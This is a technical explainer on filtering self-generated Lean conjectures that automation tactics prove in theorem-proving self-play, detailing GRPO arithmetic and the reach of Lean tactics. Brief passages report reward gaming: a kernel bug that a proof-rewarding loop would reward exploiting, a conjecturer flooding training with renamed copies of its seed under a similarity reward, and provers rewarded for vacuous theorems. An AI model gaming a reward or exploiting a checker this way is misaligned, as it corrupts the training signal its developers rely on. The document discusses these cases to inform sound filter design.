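# Filtering out self-generated Lean conjectures that automation proves

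## What are self-generated conjectures, and why discard the ones automation proves?

A self-generated conjecture is a mathematical statement that a language model writes in a formal language so that a model can practise proving it. A computer can fully check proofs in such a language. These conjectures address a shortage of useful practice problems. A model trained on a fixed list soon solves the problems within its reach and fails at the rest, and it learns little from failed attempts. In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), which used the proof assistant Isabelle, only 131 of the 2.5 million proofs generated for still-unproved statements at one checkpoint were correct. During the same kind of training, the model proved at least 47% of its own conjectures.

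A model that writes its own exercises can also make them far too easy. The proof assistant Lean comes with tactics, which are commands that build all or part of a proof. Some tactics can close a statement, meaning they prove it with no other step. An automation filter runs a fixed list of tactics on each new statement, with a fixed limit on time or steps for each tactic, and rejects the statement if any of them closes it.

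### Lean, its kernel and `sorry`

Lean is a programming language and an interactive theorem prover. It treats a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the term has the right type. A small program called the kernel does this and, according to the Lean Language Reference, "does nothing other than check proof terms". Tactics run outside the kernel and produce terms for it to check, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself make a false theorem pass.

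Because the kernel is small, other people can write replacements for it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several independent checkers that accept all of Lean's main library, the fastest in about a minute. Even a small kernel can have bugs, though. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a July 2026 release that fixed a bug through which malicious code could get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement. A training loop that rewards accepted proofs would also reward exploiting such a bug.

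The main library is Mathlib, a community project of nearly two million lines according to Lean's website. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) counts more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in it as of September 2026. Models that write conjectures use its definitions and often start from one of its theorems.

A complete Lean theorem can be very short. This one is adapted from an example in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026):

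```lean
theorem turn_around (m n : Nat) (h : m = n) : n = m := by
  exact h.symm
```

The variables (two natural numbers) and a hypothesis `h`, that `m = n`, come after the name. The conclusion comes after the last colon before `:=`. `by` starts the proof, and its single tactic, `exact h.symm`, gives `h` with its sides swapped, `n = m`.

If `sorry` replaces that last line, Lean still accepts the file, with a warning. `sorry` uses an axiom that can prove anything, so according to Lean's manual it should not appear in finished proofs. It is useful for conjecturing, though. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) counts a generated theorem as valid if it compiles with `sorry` as its proof and produces no errors or warnings except the one about `sorry`. A proposition that passes is well-formed, meaning that Lean can interpret every symbol in it. A proposition without a proof is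 called a statement, and it may be true or false.

### One round of the loop

In the training loop, the conjecturer writes new statements and the prover tries to prove them. Some papers call these roles the proposer and the solver. They can be two models or one model with two prompts. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes the conjecturer's output as a curriculum for the prover.

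Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a typical version. Each round starts from a set of 3,323 target theorems. For every target that the prover has not yet solved, the conjecturer reads the target and writes one related statement that should be simpler. (An existing theorem that serves as a starting point in this way is a seed.) The prover then writes eight complete proofs for each target and each new statement, and Lean marks every attempt 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it does not. The share of attempts that pass is the solve rate:

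solve rate = (accepted proofs) / (attempts)

The round ends by updating the prover toward the proofs that Lean accepted and the conjecturer toward the statements that got a high reward. Bailey and colleagues base this reward on the solve rate. Unsolved statements and the easiest 30% of the batch get zero. Any other statement gets one minus its solve rate, so a statement solved once in eight attempts gets 7/8 and one solved four times gets 1/2. They multiply this by a quality score from a third model. A reward of this general shape, zero for unsolved statements and otherwise rising as the solve rate falls, is called a difficulty reward.

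### What a statement is worth if the prover always solves it

Much of current training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the attempts with one another. It turns each attempt's reward R into an advantage A, a number that sets how hard training pushes the model toward that attempt or, if the number is negative, away from it:

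A = (R − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With k successes in G attempts, μ = k/G and σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

If the prover succeeds on all eight attempts, the mean is 1, so every numerator is 1 − 1 = 0, and σ is also 0. The formula then gives 0/0. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the eight correct proofs don't change the model.

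Now suppose two of the eight attempts succeed. The mean is 0.25 and σ is √12 / 8, or about 0.433. Each of the two accepted proofs gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the six failures gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the two proofs more likely and the six failures less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the update for a group is exactly σ times the contrast between its correct and incorrect attempts. For eight attempts, σ peaks at 0.5 when four succeed and is zero when all pass or all fail.

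Even when a prover's success on a statement is uncertain, all eight attempts can succeed or all can fail, which leaves no training signal. If the prover's chance of success is p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% for p = 0.95 and 10% for p = 0.25. On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with no signal at 44% for groups of eight. Groups in which every attempt succeeds also become more common as the model improves. *DAPO* (2025) found that the share of problems a model answered correctly every time rose during training, leaving fewer problems in each batch that had any effect. Neither measurement used Lean, but the arithmetic is the same for any pass-or-fail checker.

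Zero advantage arises only in methods that compare attempts within a group. A method that fine-tunes the prover on its correct proofs would keep training on easy ones, so the designers of such loops exclude them by rule. Dong and Ma, for example, drop proofs as trivial if the prover solves the statement in at least half of its attempts. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes the effect of adding artificial failures to an all-correct group. The advantages become nonzero and grow with each added failure, but the paper finds that larger advantages do not bring better performance. Onda and colleagues label conjectures as trivial if the tactic `aesop` closes them, but keep them for GRPO training to have more data.

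The calculation concerns statements that the *prover* always solves, while an automation filter finds statements that a *tactic* closes. It is reasonable to infer that the prover always solves these too, since a one-line proof is easy to write, but this isn't guaranteed because the prover still has to produce that line itself.

If the inference holds, the filter saves substantial compute, because a proof attempt takes just as much compute when the model learns nothing from it. Dong and Ma sampled 32 proofs per statement in each round, and their Lean run generated 241 million proofs and 3.6 million conjectures. In early experiments, Lean took twice as long to verify the proofs as the model took to generate them, until they added a penalty for slow proofs. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that, in a similar loop on coding tasks, updating the model's parameters took 14 of the 163 seconds in a training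 step. The rest went to generating tasks and attempts, estimating solve rates, and overhead. Rejecting a statement beforehand avoids all the attempts to prove it, but the filter has to run its tactics on every statement, including those that survive.

The number of conjectures per round is also limited. Dong and Ma cap it at the number of dataset statements still unproved and choose at random among the candidates, while Bailey and colleagues allow one new statement per unsolved target. Under such a cap, a trivial statement takes a place that a better one could have had, though neither team measured this effect. Bailey and colleagues did observe a related problem. When they trained the prover with a method that drove its solve rates toward 0 and 1, hardly any statement earned a reward, and the conjecturer failed to learn.

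### Easy, false, vacuous and duplicate

It is tempting to treat the automation filter as a general test of quality. Four statements show how narrow it is.

```lean
theorem easy : 2 + 2 ≠ 5 := by sorry

theorem too_strong (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
    ∀ n : ℕ, (1 + x)^(2*n) ≥ 1 + x^n := by sorry

theorem no_such_x (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x ≤ 1) (h₂ : 2 < x) :
    (1 + x)^2 = 7 := by sorry

theorem needs_idea (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) :
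    ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 1 → (1 + x)^(2*n) ≥ 1 + x^n := by sorry
```

The first is an example from the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. The tactic `decide` proves it in one step by evaluating the claim, so it is the kind of conjecture the filter is meant to discard.

`needs_idea` is a conjecture that Dong and Ma's model wrote from the seed 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)². It can be proved by noting that (1 + x)²ⁿ is at least (1 + x)ⁿ, then expanding (1 + x)ⁿ. The expansion contains the terms 1 and xⁿ, and none of the others is negative. The proof isn't deep, but it requires the idea of expanding the power, and a prover that succeeds in only some attempts can learn from the difference between those and the failures.

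`too_strong` is the same statement without the hypothesis n ≥ 1. It is false because at n = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. No tactic can prove it, so it passes the automation filter, as `needs_idea` does. The prover then fails at every attempt, and the group gives no training signal, just like a group with eight successes. Catching such a statement requires proving its negation. Tactics occasionally do this, as when `decide` is given `1 ≠ 1` and reports that it has proved the proposition false. More often a tactic just fails, which is no evidence of whether the statement is true or false.

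`no_such_x` is vacuous because no number is both at most 1 and greater than 2. Its hypotheses contradict each other, so anything follows from them, including (1 + x)² = 7. The statement is formally true, and Lean will accept a proof of it without any sign of a problem. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a Lean user derived 3 = 4 from the hypothesis 1 = 2 and showed that Lean listed no axioms behind the proof. According to the reference manual, whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means are separate questions, and vacuous statements show the difference most clearly. An automation filter with a tactic for linear inequalities would reject `no_such_x`, but only because its contradiction is easy to find. If the contradiction were hard to find, the statement would pass the filter, and a prover that found it would be rewarded for proving a vacuous theorem.

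Being a duplicate is a separate property, because it depends on what else is in the collection. Renaming `x` to `y` throughout `needs_idea` produces a statement that is exactly as hard as the original but adds nothing to it. Conjecturers produce many such copies if the reward allows it. In one *CompassPlay* run on Lean, the reward favoured statements with proofs resembling the seed's, and the share of near-copies of the seed reached 96% by the 75th round. A separate audit of one round found that 77.5% were the seed with only the names changed. The prover solved all of these in some attempts but not in others, so they were not trivial for it. With a plain difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by the 40th round.

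To find duplicates, Onda and colleagues use `exact?`, a tactic that searches for an existing theorem matching the goal. They load the earlier conjectures alongside Mathlib, with `sorry` in place of each proof, so the search covers them too. If the tactic finds a match among these conjectures, the new statement repeats an earlier one or follows directly from it. The match does not show that either statement is true, because the earlier one still rests on `sorry`.

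These labels can overlap. A vacuous statement may also be easy, and a duplicate may be hard or false. Only falsity excludes other labels, because a false statement cannot be vacuous and, if the kernel is sound, no tactic can prove it.

The conjectures that survive an automation filter are therefore a mixture of hard truths and falsehoods, in unknown proportion. Onda and colleagues write that the truth of conjectures that neither `exact?` nor `aesop` can prove "remains undetermined". Stronger provers settle some of these conjectures but not all. On 192 of their topology conjectures, which they had not sorted into true and false, a prover with 7 billion parameters solved 47 in 128 attempts each, and 50 after further training on them. The other 142 may be difficult or false. Dong and Ma examined by hand 20 statements that their prover had failed to prove, and judged 13 of them unprovable. A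 model had translated those statements from ordinary mathematical language, so the proportion may be different for self-generated conjectures. One cause they name is a missing assumption, which is also what is wrong with `too_strong`.

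## What can Lean's automation tactics prove on their own?

The tactics in an automation filter cover different statements, and what a failure means depends on the tactic. Some tactics contain a decision procedure, an algorithm that settles every statement in a restricted class, such as linear inequalities over the integers. If the procedure finishes on a statement in its class without finding a proof, the statement is false. Other tactics are heuristic searches, which try steps that often work. When a search fails, the statement may be false, or it may be true with a two-line proof that the search missed.

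Even a decision procedure gives no information about statements outside its class or statements on which it runs out of time or steps. Unless noted otherwise, the tactics below run with default options and no hints, as they would in a simple filter.

### Rewriting: `simp`

`simp` simplifies the goal, which is the proposition still to prove. It uses lemmas that library authors have tagged with the attribute `[simp]`, most of which are equations or equivalences whose right side is simpler than the left. `simp` replaces any part of the goal that matches a left side with the corresponding right side, and repeats until nothing matches. If the goal becomes `True`, the proof is finished. The Lean Language Reference's *Tactic Reference* gives the example `(if True then x + 2 else 3) = x + 2`, where `simp` replaces the conditional with its first branch, making the two sides identical. `simp` also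 runs small programs that calculate with concrete numbers, so it can turn `2 + 2` into `4`.

By default, `simp` doesn't use a theorem's hypotheses to rewrite the goal, so it can't prove the one-line theorem `turn_around` from the previous section, which derives n = m from the hypothesis m = n. The variant `simp [*]` does use hypotheses and proves it. A stronger variant, `simp_all`, repeatedly simplifies the hypotheses and the goal together until nothing changes. A filter that includes `simp_all` will catch easy statements that one with plain `simp` misses.

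Definitions can also keep `simp` from proving a statement. When `simp` compares a lemma with part of the goal, it unfolds only definitions marked as reducible, because most comparisons fail and unfolding everything would be slow. It can therefore fail on a statement that is obvious once a definition is unfolded, unless the call names that definition, as in `simp [f]`.

The set of tagged lemmas also changes over time. Tan (2026), in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, gives this as the reason for the official advice not to use `simp` unless it closes the goal. The same filter can therefore produce different results under two versions of Mathlib.

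`simp` is a heuristic, so its failure to prove a statement normally doesn't show whether the statement is true. The exception is when `simp` reduces a statement without hypotheses to `False`. This refutes the statement, because each rewrite replaces the goal with an equivalent one. A filter that records only whether `simp` proved the statement loses that information.

### Computing an answer: `decide` and `norm_num`

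`decide` tries to prove a proposition by running its `Decidable` instance, a small program that returns a proof of either the proposition or its negation. Only some propositions have such an instance. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2020) describes the underlying type as a disjunction of p and not-p that carries evidence. Lean builds instances for larger propositions from instances for their parts. For `2 + 2 ≠ 5`, it needs one for equality of natural numbers and one for negation. If the program returns `isTrue h`, then `h` is the proof. If it returns a proof of the negation, `decide` reports that the statement is false.

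By default, Lean's elaborator, which turns source text into terms, performs this evaluation, and the kernel repeats it when it checks the proof. With `decide +kernel`, only the kernel evaluates the instance. It does so once and can unfold every definition.

For propositions that Lean can evaluate in this way, `decide` is a decision procedure. Several kinds of statement fall outside that class:

- The goal may not contain free variables. `decide +revert` first turns them into "for all" quantifiers, which helps if they range over a finite type. A claim about every natural number usually remains out of reach, because no calculation can go through infinitely many cases.
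- Real numbers don't work. As Tan explains, `decide` can compute with natural numbers, integers, finite types and finite sets, but not with reals.
- Evaluation can get stuck on functions defined by well-founded recursion, where a separate proof shows that the function terminates.

The axiom of choice provides a `Decidable` instance for every proposition, but evaluating that instance stops at the axiom, so `decide` fails without determining whether the proposition is true.

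Two variants of `decide` can prove more statements. `decide_cbv` evaluates by rewriting with each function's defining equations, so it can handle well-founded recursion while using only Lean's three standard axioms. `native_decide` compiles the program and runs it. According to the Lean Language Reference, this can be much faster but adds the whole compiler to the code that users must trust.

`norm_num` evaluates expressions made of numerals. According to Mathlib's source code, it supports addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, inverses, powers and remainders over types that include the natural, real and complex numbers. It proves goals that compare two numerical expressions using =, ≠, < or ≤. It can prove |3 − 7| = 4 over the reals, an example in Imperial College London's *norm_num*, although `decide` cannot compute with reals. `norm_num` works out explicit numbers and proves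 that each expression equals the number found, rather than running a program on the real numbers themselves.

The tactic consists of a driver based on `simp` and a set of extensions, which anyone can add to. Each extension has patterns for the expressions it handles and returns an explicit number or a truth value, with a proof. For example, one extension proves that specific numbers are prime, though its Mathlib documentation warns of trouble with numbers above 25 bits.

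`norm_num` also closes some goals that have nothing to do with numerals, because its driver runs `simp`. Imperial College London tells students not to use it on goals with variables. It might well prove x + 0 = x, but only through `simp`, and more slowly. A filter that tries both tactics therefore repeats some work. If a statement is purely numerical and all its operations have extensions, `norm_num` determines whether it is true, so a failure suggests the statement is false. On statements with variables, it is as heuristic as `simp`.

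### Linear arithmetic over the integers: `omega`

`omega` handles statements about integers and natural numbers in which variables are only added and multiplied by fixed numbers. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Alex Best gives 4n + 5m as an expression it can handle and n² as one it cannot. Kim Morrison points out elsewhere in the archive that `omega` does not work over the rationals.

Lean's *omega* describes the `omega` tactic's algorithm, which follows a method by William Pugh. The tactic adds the negation of the goal to the hypotheses, rewrites them all as linear equations and inequalities over the integers, and looks for a contradiction. For instance, if x / m appears for a fixed number m, `omega` replaces it with a new variable α and adds the constraint 0 ≤ x − mα ≤ m − 1. Subtraction of natural numbers needs two cases, because Lean defines a − b as 0 when b is larger than a.

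Next, `omega` divides each constraint by the greatest common divisor of its coefficients and rounds the constants. This step alone proves that 2x + 4y ≠ 5 for all integers x and y. The negated goal is 2x + 4y = 5, which means 2x + 4y ≤ 5 and 2x + 4y ≥ 5. Dividing by 2 and rounding gives x + 2y ≤ 2 and x + 2y ≥ 3, a contradiction.

If no contradiction has appeared, `omega` solves the equations to eliminate variables and then turns to the inequalities. To eliminate x, it pairs every lower bound f ≤ cx with every upper bound c′x ≤ f′, where c and c′ are positive. Multiplying the lower bound by c′ and the upper bound by c gives

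c′f ≤ cc′x ≤ cf′

and so c′f ≤ cf′, which no longer contains x. The resulting system is called the real shadow. If it has no solution, neither did the original, and the proof is complete.

The converse fails because the real shadow guarantees only a real x between the two bounds, not an integer. The converse does hold if all the lower bounds on x, or all the upper bounds, have coefficient 1, and `omega` eliminates such a variable whenever there is one. In the remaining cases Pugh's method needs two further steps, which Lean's `omega` does not implement. The "dark shadow" strengthens each new inequality to cf′ − c′f ≥ (c − 1)(c′ − 1), a gap wide enough to guarantee an integer. The "grey shadows" check the narrower gaps one by one.

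A system of inequalities in the Lean Language Reference shows the effect:

27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4

No integers x and y satisfy both conditions. Eliminating x gives 190y ≥ 145 and 190y ≤ 425, so y can only be 1 or 2. If y = 1, the first condition requires 14 ≤ 11x ≤ 32, so x = 2, but the second requires 7x ≤ 13. If y = 2, the first condition requires x = 1, but the second requires 7x ≥ 8. `omega` never checks the two values of y separately. The real shadow it computes is the range 1 ≤ y ≤ 2, which has solutions, so `omega` must fail. Eliminating y first doesn't help, because that leaves 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, which also has solutions.

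`omega` is therefore not a full decision procedure, according to its documentation, so its failure on a linear statement doesn't prove the statement false. The Lean 3 version was incomplete in the same way, according to the mathlib3 documentation. The developers describe such failures as relatively rare in practical problems, but that is an impression from ordinary use rather than a measurement on machine-written conjectures.

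`omega` also treats a product of variables as a single unknown, and a·b and b·a count as different unknowns. It therefore finds no contradiction between a·b < 0 and b·a > 0.

The newer tactic `lia` covers the same kind of arithmetic without the missing steps. It assigns integer values to the variables one at a time. When a partial assignment violates a constraint, it adds a constraint that follows from the existing ones and tries again. According to the Lean Language Reference, this search is complete for linear integer arithmetic, so `lia` is a decision procedure unless it reaches its step limit.

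### Inequalities and algebra over other numbers

`linarith` does for the rationals and reals roughly what `omega` does for the integers. It negates the goal and looks for a way to add up multiples of the known inequalities so that everything cancels and an absurdity such as 0 < 0 remains. Mathlib Manual's *Automation* has an example with three hypotheses:

2x < 3y, −4x + 2z < 0 and 12y − 4z < 0

Four times the first, plus twice the second, plus the third gives

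4(2x − 3y) + 2(−4x + 2z) + (12y − 4z) < 0

All the terms on the left cancel, leaving 0 < 0. The same method proves the vacuous statement `no_such_x` from the previous section in one step.

In theory, `linarith` proves every true statement of linear arithmetic over the rationals. It is incomplete for integers and natural numbers, and it normally ignores hypotheses of the form a ≠ b. Small differences in notation can also make it fail. For example, it cannot prove `id x ≥ x`, where `id` returns its input unchanged, because it treats `id x` and `x` as different unknowns.

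`nlinarith` extends `linarith` to some nonlinear goals. It multiplies pairs of known inequalities, adds facts such as "squares are never negative", and passes the enlarged list to `linarith`. The success of this heuristic depends on whether it tries the useful product. For example, 2ab ≤ a² + b² follows by linear arithmetic once (a − b)² ≥ 0 is supplied. People who write proofs by hand often give `nlinarith` such facts as hints, but an automatic filter cannot determine which hint a new statement needs.

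`ring` proves equations that follow from the axioms of commutative rings, or of semirings such as the natural numbers. It rewrites both sides in a standard form and compares them, according to Mathlib's documentation of the tactic's core. Variables may appear in exponents, so it can prove 2ⁿ⁺¹·m = 2·2ⁿ·m. It does not use hypotheses. The Mathlib Manual's *Algebra* shows `ring` failing to derive x + x > 5 from x·2 > 5, because the goal is not an equation.

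`ring` is a decision procedure for polynomial identities, but its failure shows only that an equation doesn't follow from the ring axioms alone. The equation may still follow from the hypotheses or from a special property of the numbers involved. For example, (x + 16)(x − 16) = x² is false for ordinary integers but true for 8-bit integers, where 256 equals 0.

`positivity` proves goals of the forms 0 ≤ e, 0 < e and e ≠ 0. It works from the inside of the expression outwards, combining the signs of the parts. Given 3 < a, it proves that a³ and a are positive, and therefore that 0 ≤ a³ + a. The sign of a difference doesn't follow from the signs of its parts, so this method cannot prove 0 ≤ a² − 2ab + b², although the right side equals (a − b)².

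### Searching for a proof: `tauto`, `aesop` and `exact?`

`tauto` handles "and", "or", "if and only if" and similar connectives. It takes apart hypotheses built with them, splits the goal the same way, and tries to prove each piece by reflexivity (everything equals itself) or by applying the hypotheses to one another. It does no arithmetic, so it treats x < 3 and x < 4 as unrelated propositions.

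Truth tables can decide every statement of pure propositional logic, but the documentation of `tauto` doesn't describe the tactic as a decision procedure for that class. It describes the last step as a call to `solve_by_elim`, a backtracking search with a default depth of six. It is therefore safest to infer nothing about a statement from `tauto` failing to prove it.

`aesop` is a general search over a configurable set of rules. Library authors register rules with the `@[aesop]` attribute and assign each to one of three phases. Normalization rules run first and simplify every goal. By default they include a call to `simp_all`, so `aesop` closes many of the goals that simplification alone can close. `aesop` then applies safe rules without considering alternatives. An unsafe rule may lead to a dead end, so it has a percentage estimating how likely it is to succeed. `aesop` explores the most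 promising branches first and backtracks when one fails.

For example, one way to prove "p or q" is to prove p, but that fails if only q is true. The Mathlib manual's sample rule for this step is therefore marked unsafe, with an estimated 50% chance of success. Because the rules come from the library, `aesop` is strong in areas with good rules and weak in others. When Onda and colleagues label a conjecture non-trivial because `aesop` failed, the label partly reflects how much automation Mathlib has for that subject.

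`exact?`, the library search that Onda and colleagues use to find duplicates, relies on `solve_by_elim` to prove the conditions of the theorem it finds. It can prove nontrivial statements. For example, it can prove in one step that there are infinitely many primes, because Mathlib already contains a proof. A statement that `exact?` proves is therefore already known or follows directly from something known. If it fails, that shows only that the search found no match in the imported files.

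### Stronger automation: `grind` and hammers

`grind` combines several of these methods. It assumes the negation of the goal and collects facts until it reaches a contradiction. Several engines add facts to this shared collection, which the Lean Language Reference compares to a whiteboard. One tracks which terms are equal. Others apply library theorems, split the problem into cases, or solve linear arithmetic and polynomial equations. The engine for linear integer arithmetic is the `lia` procedure described above.

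A small example shows how the engines work together. Suppose that f adds 1 to a natural number, g subtracts 1, and the library contains the theorem g(f(x)) = x. The hypothesis is f(b) = a and the goal is g(a) = b. The term g(a) does not have the form g(f(x)), so the theorem doesn't match the goal as written. But `grind` has recorded that a equals f(b), so it treats g(a) as g(f(b)) and applies the theorem with x = b to obtain g(a) = b.

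`grind` fails on a slightly different goal, proving b = c from f(b) = a and f(c) = a, even though the same theorem proves it. By default, `grind` applies this theorem only when an expression of the form g(f(x)) appears, and this problem contains no g. The proof succeeds if the library's author annotates the theorem so that `grind` looks for f(x) instead. Whether `grind` proves a statement can therefore depend on an annotation that has nothing to do with how hard the mathematics is.

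`grind` is a heuristic search, although some of its engines are decision procedures. Limits on rounds of theorem application and case splits keep it from running forever, but it may reach them before it finds a proof. It is not meant for problems that need thousands of case splits, such as large pigeonhole or graph-colouring problems.

The polynomial engine is considerably stronger than `ring` because it uses hypotheses. One example in the Lean Language Reference assumes that

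a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7

and concludes that a⁴ + b⁴ = 9 − c⁴. By hand this takes a page of algebra or knowledge of Newton's identities. A filter with `grind` on its list would reject it as trivial, while one with only `ring` and `linarith` would probably let it through.

Other tactics pass the problem to an outside program. `bv_decide` handles statements about Booleans and fixed-width binary numbers, such as 64-bit machine words. It translates the goal into a propositional formula and runs CaDiCaL, a program that tests whether such formulas have a solution. CaDiCaL returns a certificate, which Lean verifies. If the proof fails, `bv_decide` gives a counterexample, which shows that the statement is false unless the goal contains a definition `bv_decide` cannot interpret. It treats such a term as an arbitrary value, so the counterexample may be spurious.

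A hammer does something similar for general mathematics by selecting library theorems that look relevant, translating them and the goal into the language of an external prover, and turning any proof that comes back into a Lean proof. Lean-auto is a tool for the translation step. Duper is a prover written in Lean that produces Lean proofs directly, so it can rebuild a proof from the theorems an external prover used. People have also used external provers without a packaged hammer. Tan cites the Equational Theories project, whose members used provers such as Vampire to prove implications or refute them by counterexample, then translated the output into Lean.

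A hammer may fail because it chose theorems poorly, because the translation lost information, or because the external prover reached its time limit. Its failure is the least informative of all, although the statements it fails to prove are likely to be harder on average than those `simp` fails to prove.

### Eight statements compared

In this table, a dagger (†) marks a result given as an example in the official documentation. The other entries follow from the documented algorithms, not from running Lean. A tactic is missing from a row if its documentation doesn't settle the outcome.

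| Statement | Tactics that close it | Tactics that fail | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 ≠ 5, natural numbers | `decide`†, `simp`, `norm_num`, `omega`, `aesop` | `positivity` | Simple calculation is enough, but the goal is not a comparison with 0. |
| 2 + 2 ≠ 5, real numbers | `norm_num` | `decide`, `omega` | `decide` cannot compute with reals, and `omega` accepts only integers and naturals. |
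| x + 0 = x, x real | `simp`, `norm_num`, `aesop`, `ring`, `linarith` | `decide`, `omega` | A tagged lemma removes the 0. The variable and the reals rule out the other two. |
| 2x + 4y ≠ 5, integers | `grind`†, `lia`, `omega` | `decide`, `linarith` | The left side is even. Over the rationals, x = 5/2 and y = 0 is a solution. |
| 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4 are contradictory, integers | `grind`†, `lia` | `omega`, `linarith` | The real shadow has solutions, and x = 1, y = 3/2 satisfies everything over the rationals. |
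| (x + 1)(x − 1) = x² − 1, x an integer | `grind`†, `ring` | `decide`, `omega` | Both sides have the same standard form, but the products are not linear. |
| If 3 < a, then 0 ≤ a³ + a, integers | `positivity`† | `omega`, `linarith` | The last two treat a³ as an unrelated unknown that could be negative. |
| p ∨ (q ∧ r) ↔ (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) | `tauto` | `decide`, `linarith` | Splitting into cases proves it. The propositions are variables, and there are no inequalities to combine. |

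The first two rows differ only in the type of number, but that difference stops `decide` and `omega` from proving the statement. A filter without `norm_num` or a similar tactic could let through very simple arithmetic stated over the reals.

The conjecture `needs_idea` from the previous section, (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ, fits none of the decidable classes. `decide`, `omega` and `lia` don't apply because x is real, and `ring` doesn't apply because the conjecture is an inequality. `linarith` would treat the two powers as unrelated unknowns. Only a heuristic such as `nlinarith`, `aesop` or `grind` could close it, and their documentation doesn't establish whether any of them does.

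## How is an automation filter built and run?

Every tactic in the previous section has gaps, so a filter usually runs several and rejects a statement if any of them succeeds. To define this exactly, let T be the list of tactics and b(t) the budget for tactic t, in seconds or steps. The filter rejects the statement τ if, for some t in T, Lean accepts

```lean
example : τ := by t
```

before t has used up b(t). (An `example` is a theorem without a name.) Otherwise the statement passes.

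It follows that a longer list or a larger budget can only reject more. Let T′ contain every tactic in T, with budgets b′ at least as large. If the first filter rejects τ, some t in T closed it within b(t). That tactic is also in T′, and a proof that finishes within b(t) finishes within b′(t), so the second filter rejects τ too. Writing R(T, b) for the set of rejected statements:

if T ⊆ T′ and b(t) ≤ b′(t) for every t in T, then R(T, b) ⊆ R(T′, b′)

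This doesn't rank every pair of filters. A filter that runs `simp` for 60 seconds may reject statements that pass a filter running `simp` and `omega` for one second each, and the second filter may reject statements that pass the first. It also doesn't show that the prover would have found the additional rejected statements easy.

The argument assumes that each tactic starts from the original statement, has its own budget and behaves the same way every time. A budget in seconds can break the last assumption, because a tactic that needs 9.8 seconds on an idle machine can exceed a ten-second limit on a busy one. Lean can instead limit heartbeats, a measure of work that doesn't depend on the machine's load. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, used a limit of 400,000 heartbeats to make their results repeatable in this way.

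Wang and colleagues' experiment also shows why it matters whether a filter designer adds a tactic or alters one. They changed how `grind` chooses its next case split, so that it tried the candidates on copies of the goal and committed to the first that led to a proof. On 44 theorems picked because a different split could have rescued a failing search, the standard version proved 39 and the altered one 42. The altered version proved five theorems that the standard one missed, but failed on two that the standard one proved. Running the standard version first, and the altered one only if it failed, proved all 44. A designer who replaces `grind` with a "stronger" version may therefore start accepting statements that the old filter rejected. Keeping the old version and adding the new one avoids this.

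### The verdict depends on the wording and the library

The definition applies to formal statements, so two formal versions of the same mathematical fact can get different verdicts. For example, 2 + 2 ≠ 5 gets different verdicts over the natural and the real numbers if the list lacks `norm_num`. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports such differences for theorems that a language model had translated into Lean. `aesop` proved one version of "the sum of four even numbers is even", but exceeded its budget by more than a factor of ten on an earlier, more complicated version. `tauto` proved one translation of "a connected graph without cycles is a tree" because that translation used a definition made of conditions joined by "and". It failed on a later translation.

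The verdict also depends on the Mathlib version. Porto used v4.29.0, in which `norm_num` has a shortcut that proves √2 irrational in one step. Porto considers this theorem non-trivial, so the test skips `norm_num` whenever a statement contains the word `Irrational`. The exception would be unnecessary in a version without the shortcut.

*ProofOptimizer* (2025) reports that the prover Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, given 64 attempts at each problem, solved 90% of the miniF2F benchmark's competition problems with Mathlib 4.9 but only 80% with 4.19. A filter's results might not change by the same amount, since a model's proofs can also break when the library renames a lemma, but the drop is still a good reason to store the Lean and Mathlib versions with every verdict. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean service that offers several versions at one address, so a designer could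 run the same list of conjectures under two of them and compare the results.

### Routine reasoning in Hipster

The idea of discarding what automation proves predates language-model conjecturers. It comes from theory exploration, in which a program receives definitions and looks for interesting lemmas about them. *Hipster* (Johansson, Rosén and colleagues, 2014) describes such a system for the proof assistant Isabelle. Its conjecturer, QuickSpec, builds expressions from the user's functions and evaluates them on random inputs. If two expressions give the same value on every input tested, QuickSpec proposes that they are equal.

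Hipster then tries two tactics on each equation. The first, for routine reasoning, runs Isabelle's simplifier and then the first-order prover Metis, with a one-second limit on Metis. If this tactic proves the equation, Hipster discards it. The second, for difficult reasoning, adds induction, and Hipster shows the user the equations that need induction. If both tactics fail, Hipster tries the equation again after it has proved another lemma.

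Johansson and colleagues treat the routine tactic as an adjustable setting, with a stronger one producing fewer lemmas. One of their examples concerns binary trees with data at the leaves. The function mirror swaps left and right throughout a tree, while leftmost and rightmost return the data at its two ends. Hipster proved two lemmas by induction:

mirror(mirror(x)) = x

leftmost(mirror(x)) = rightmost(x)

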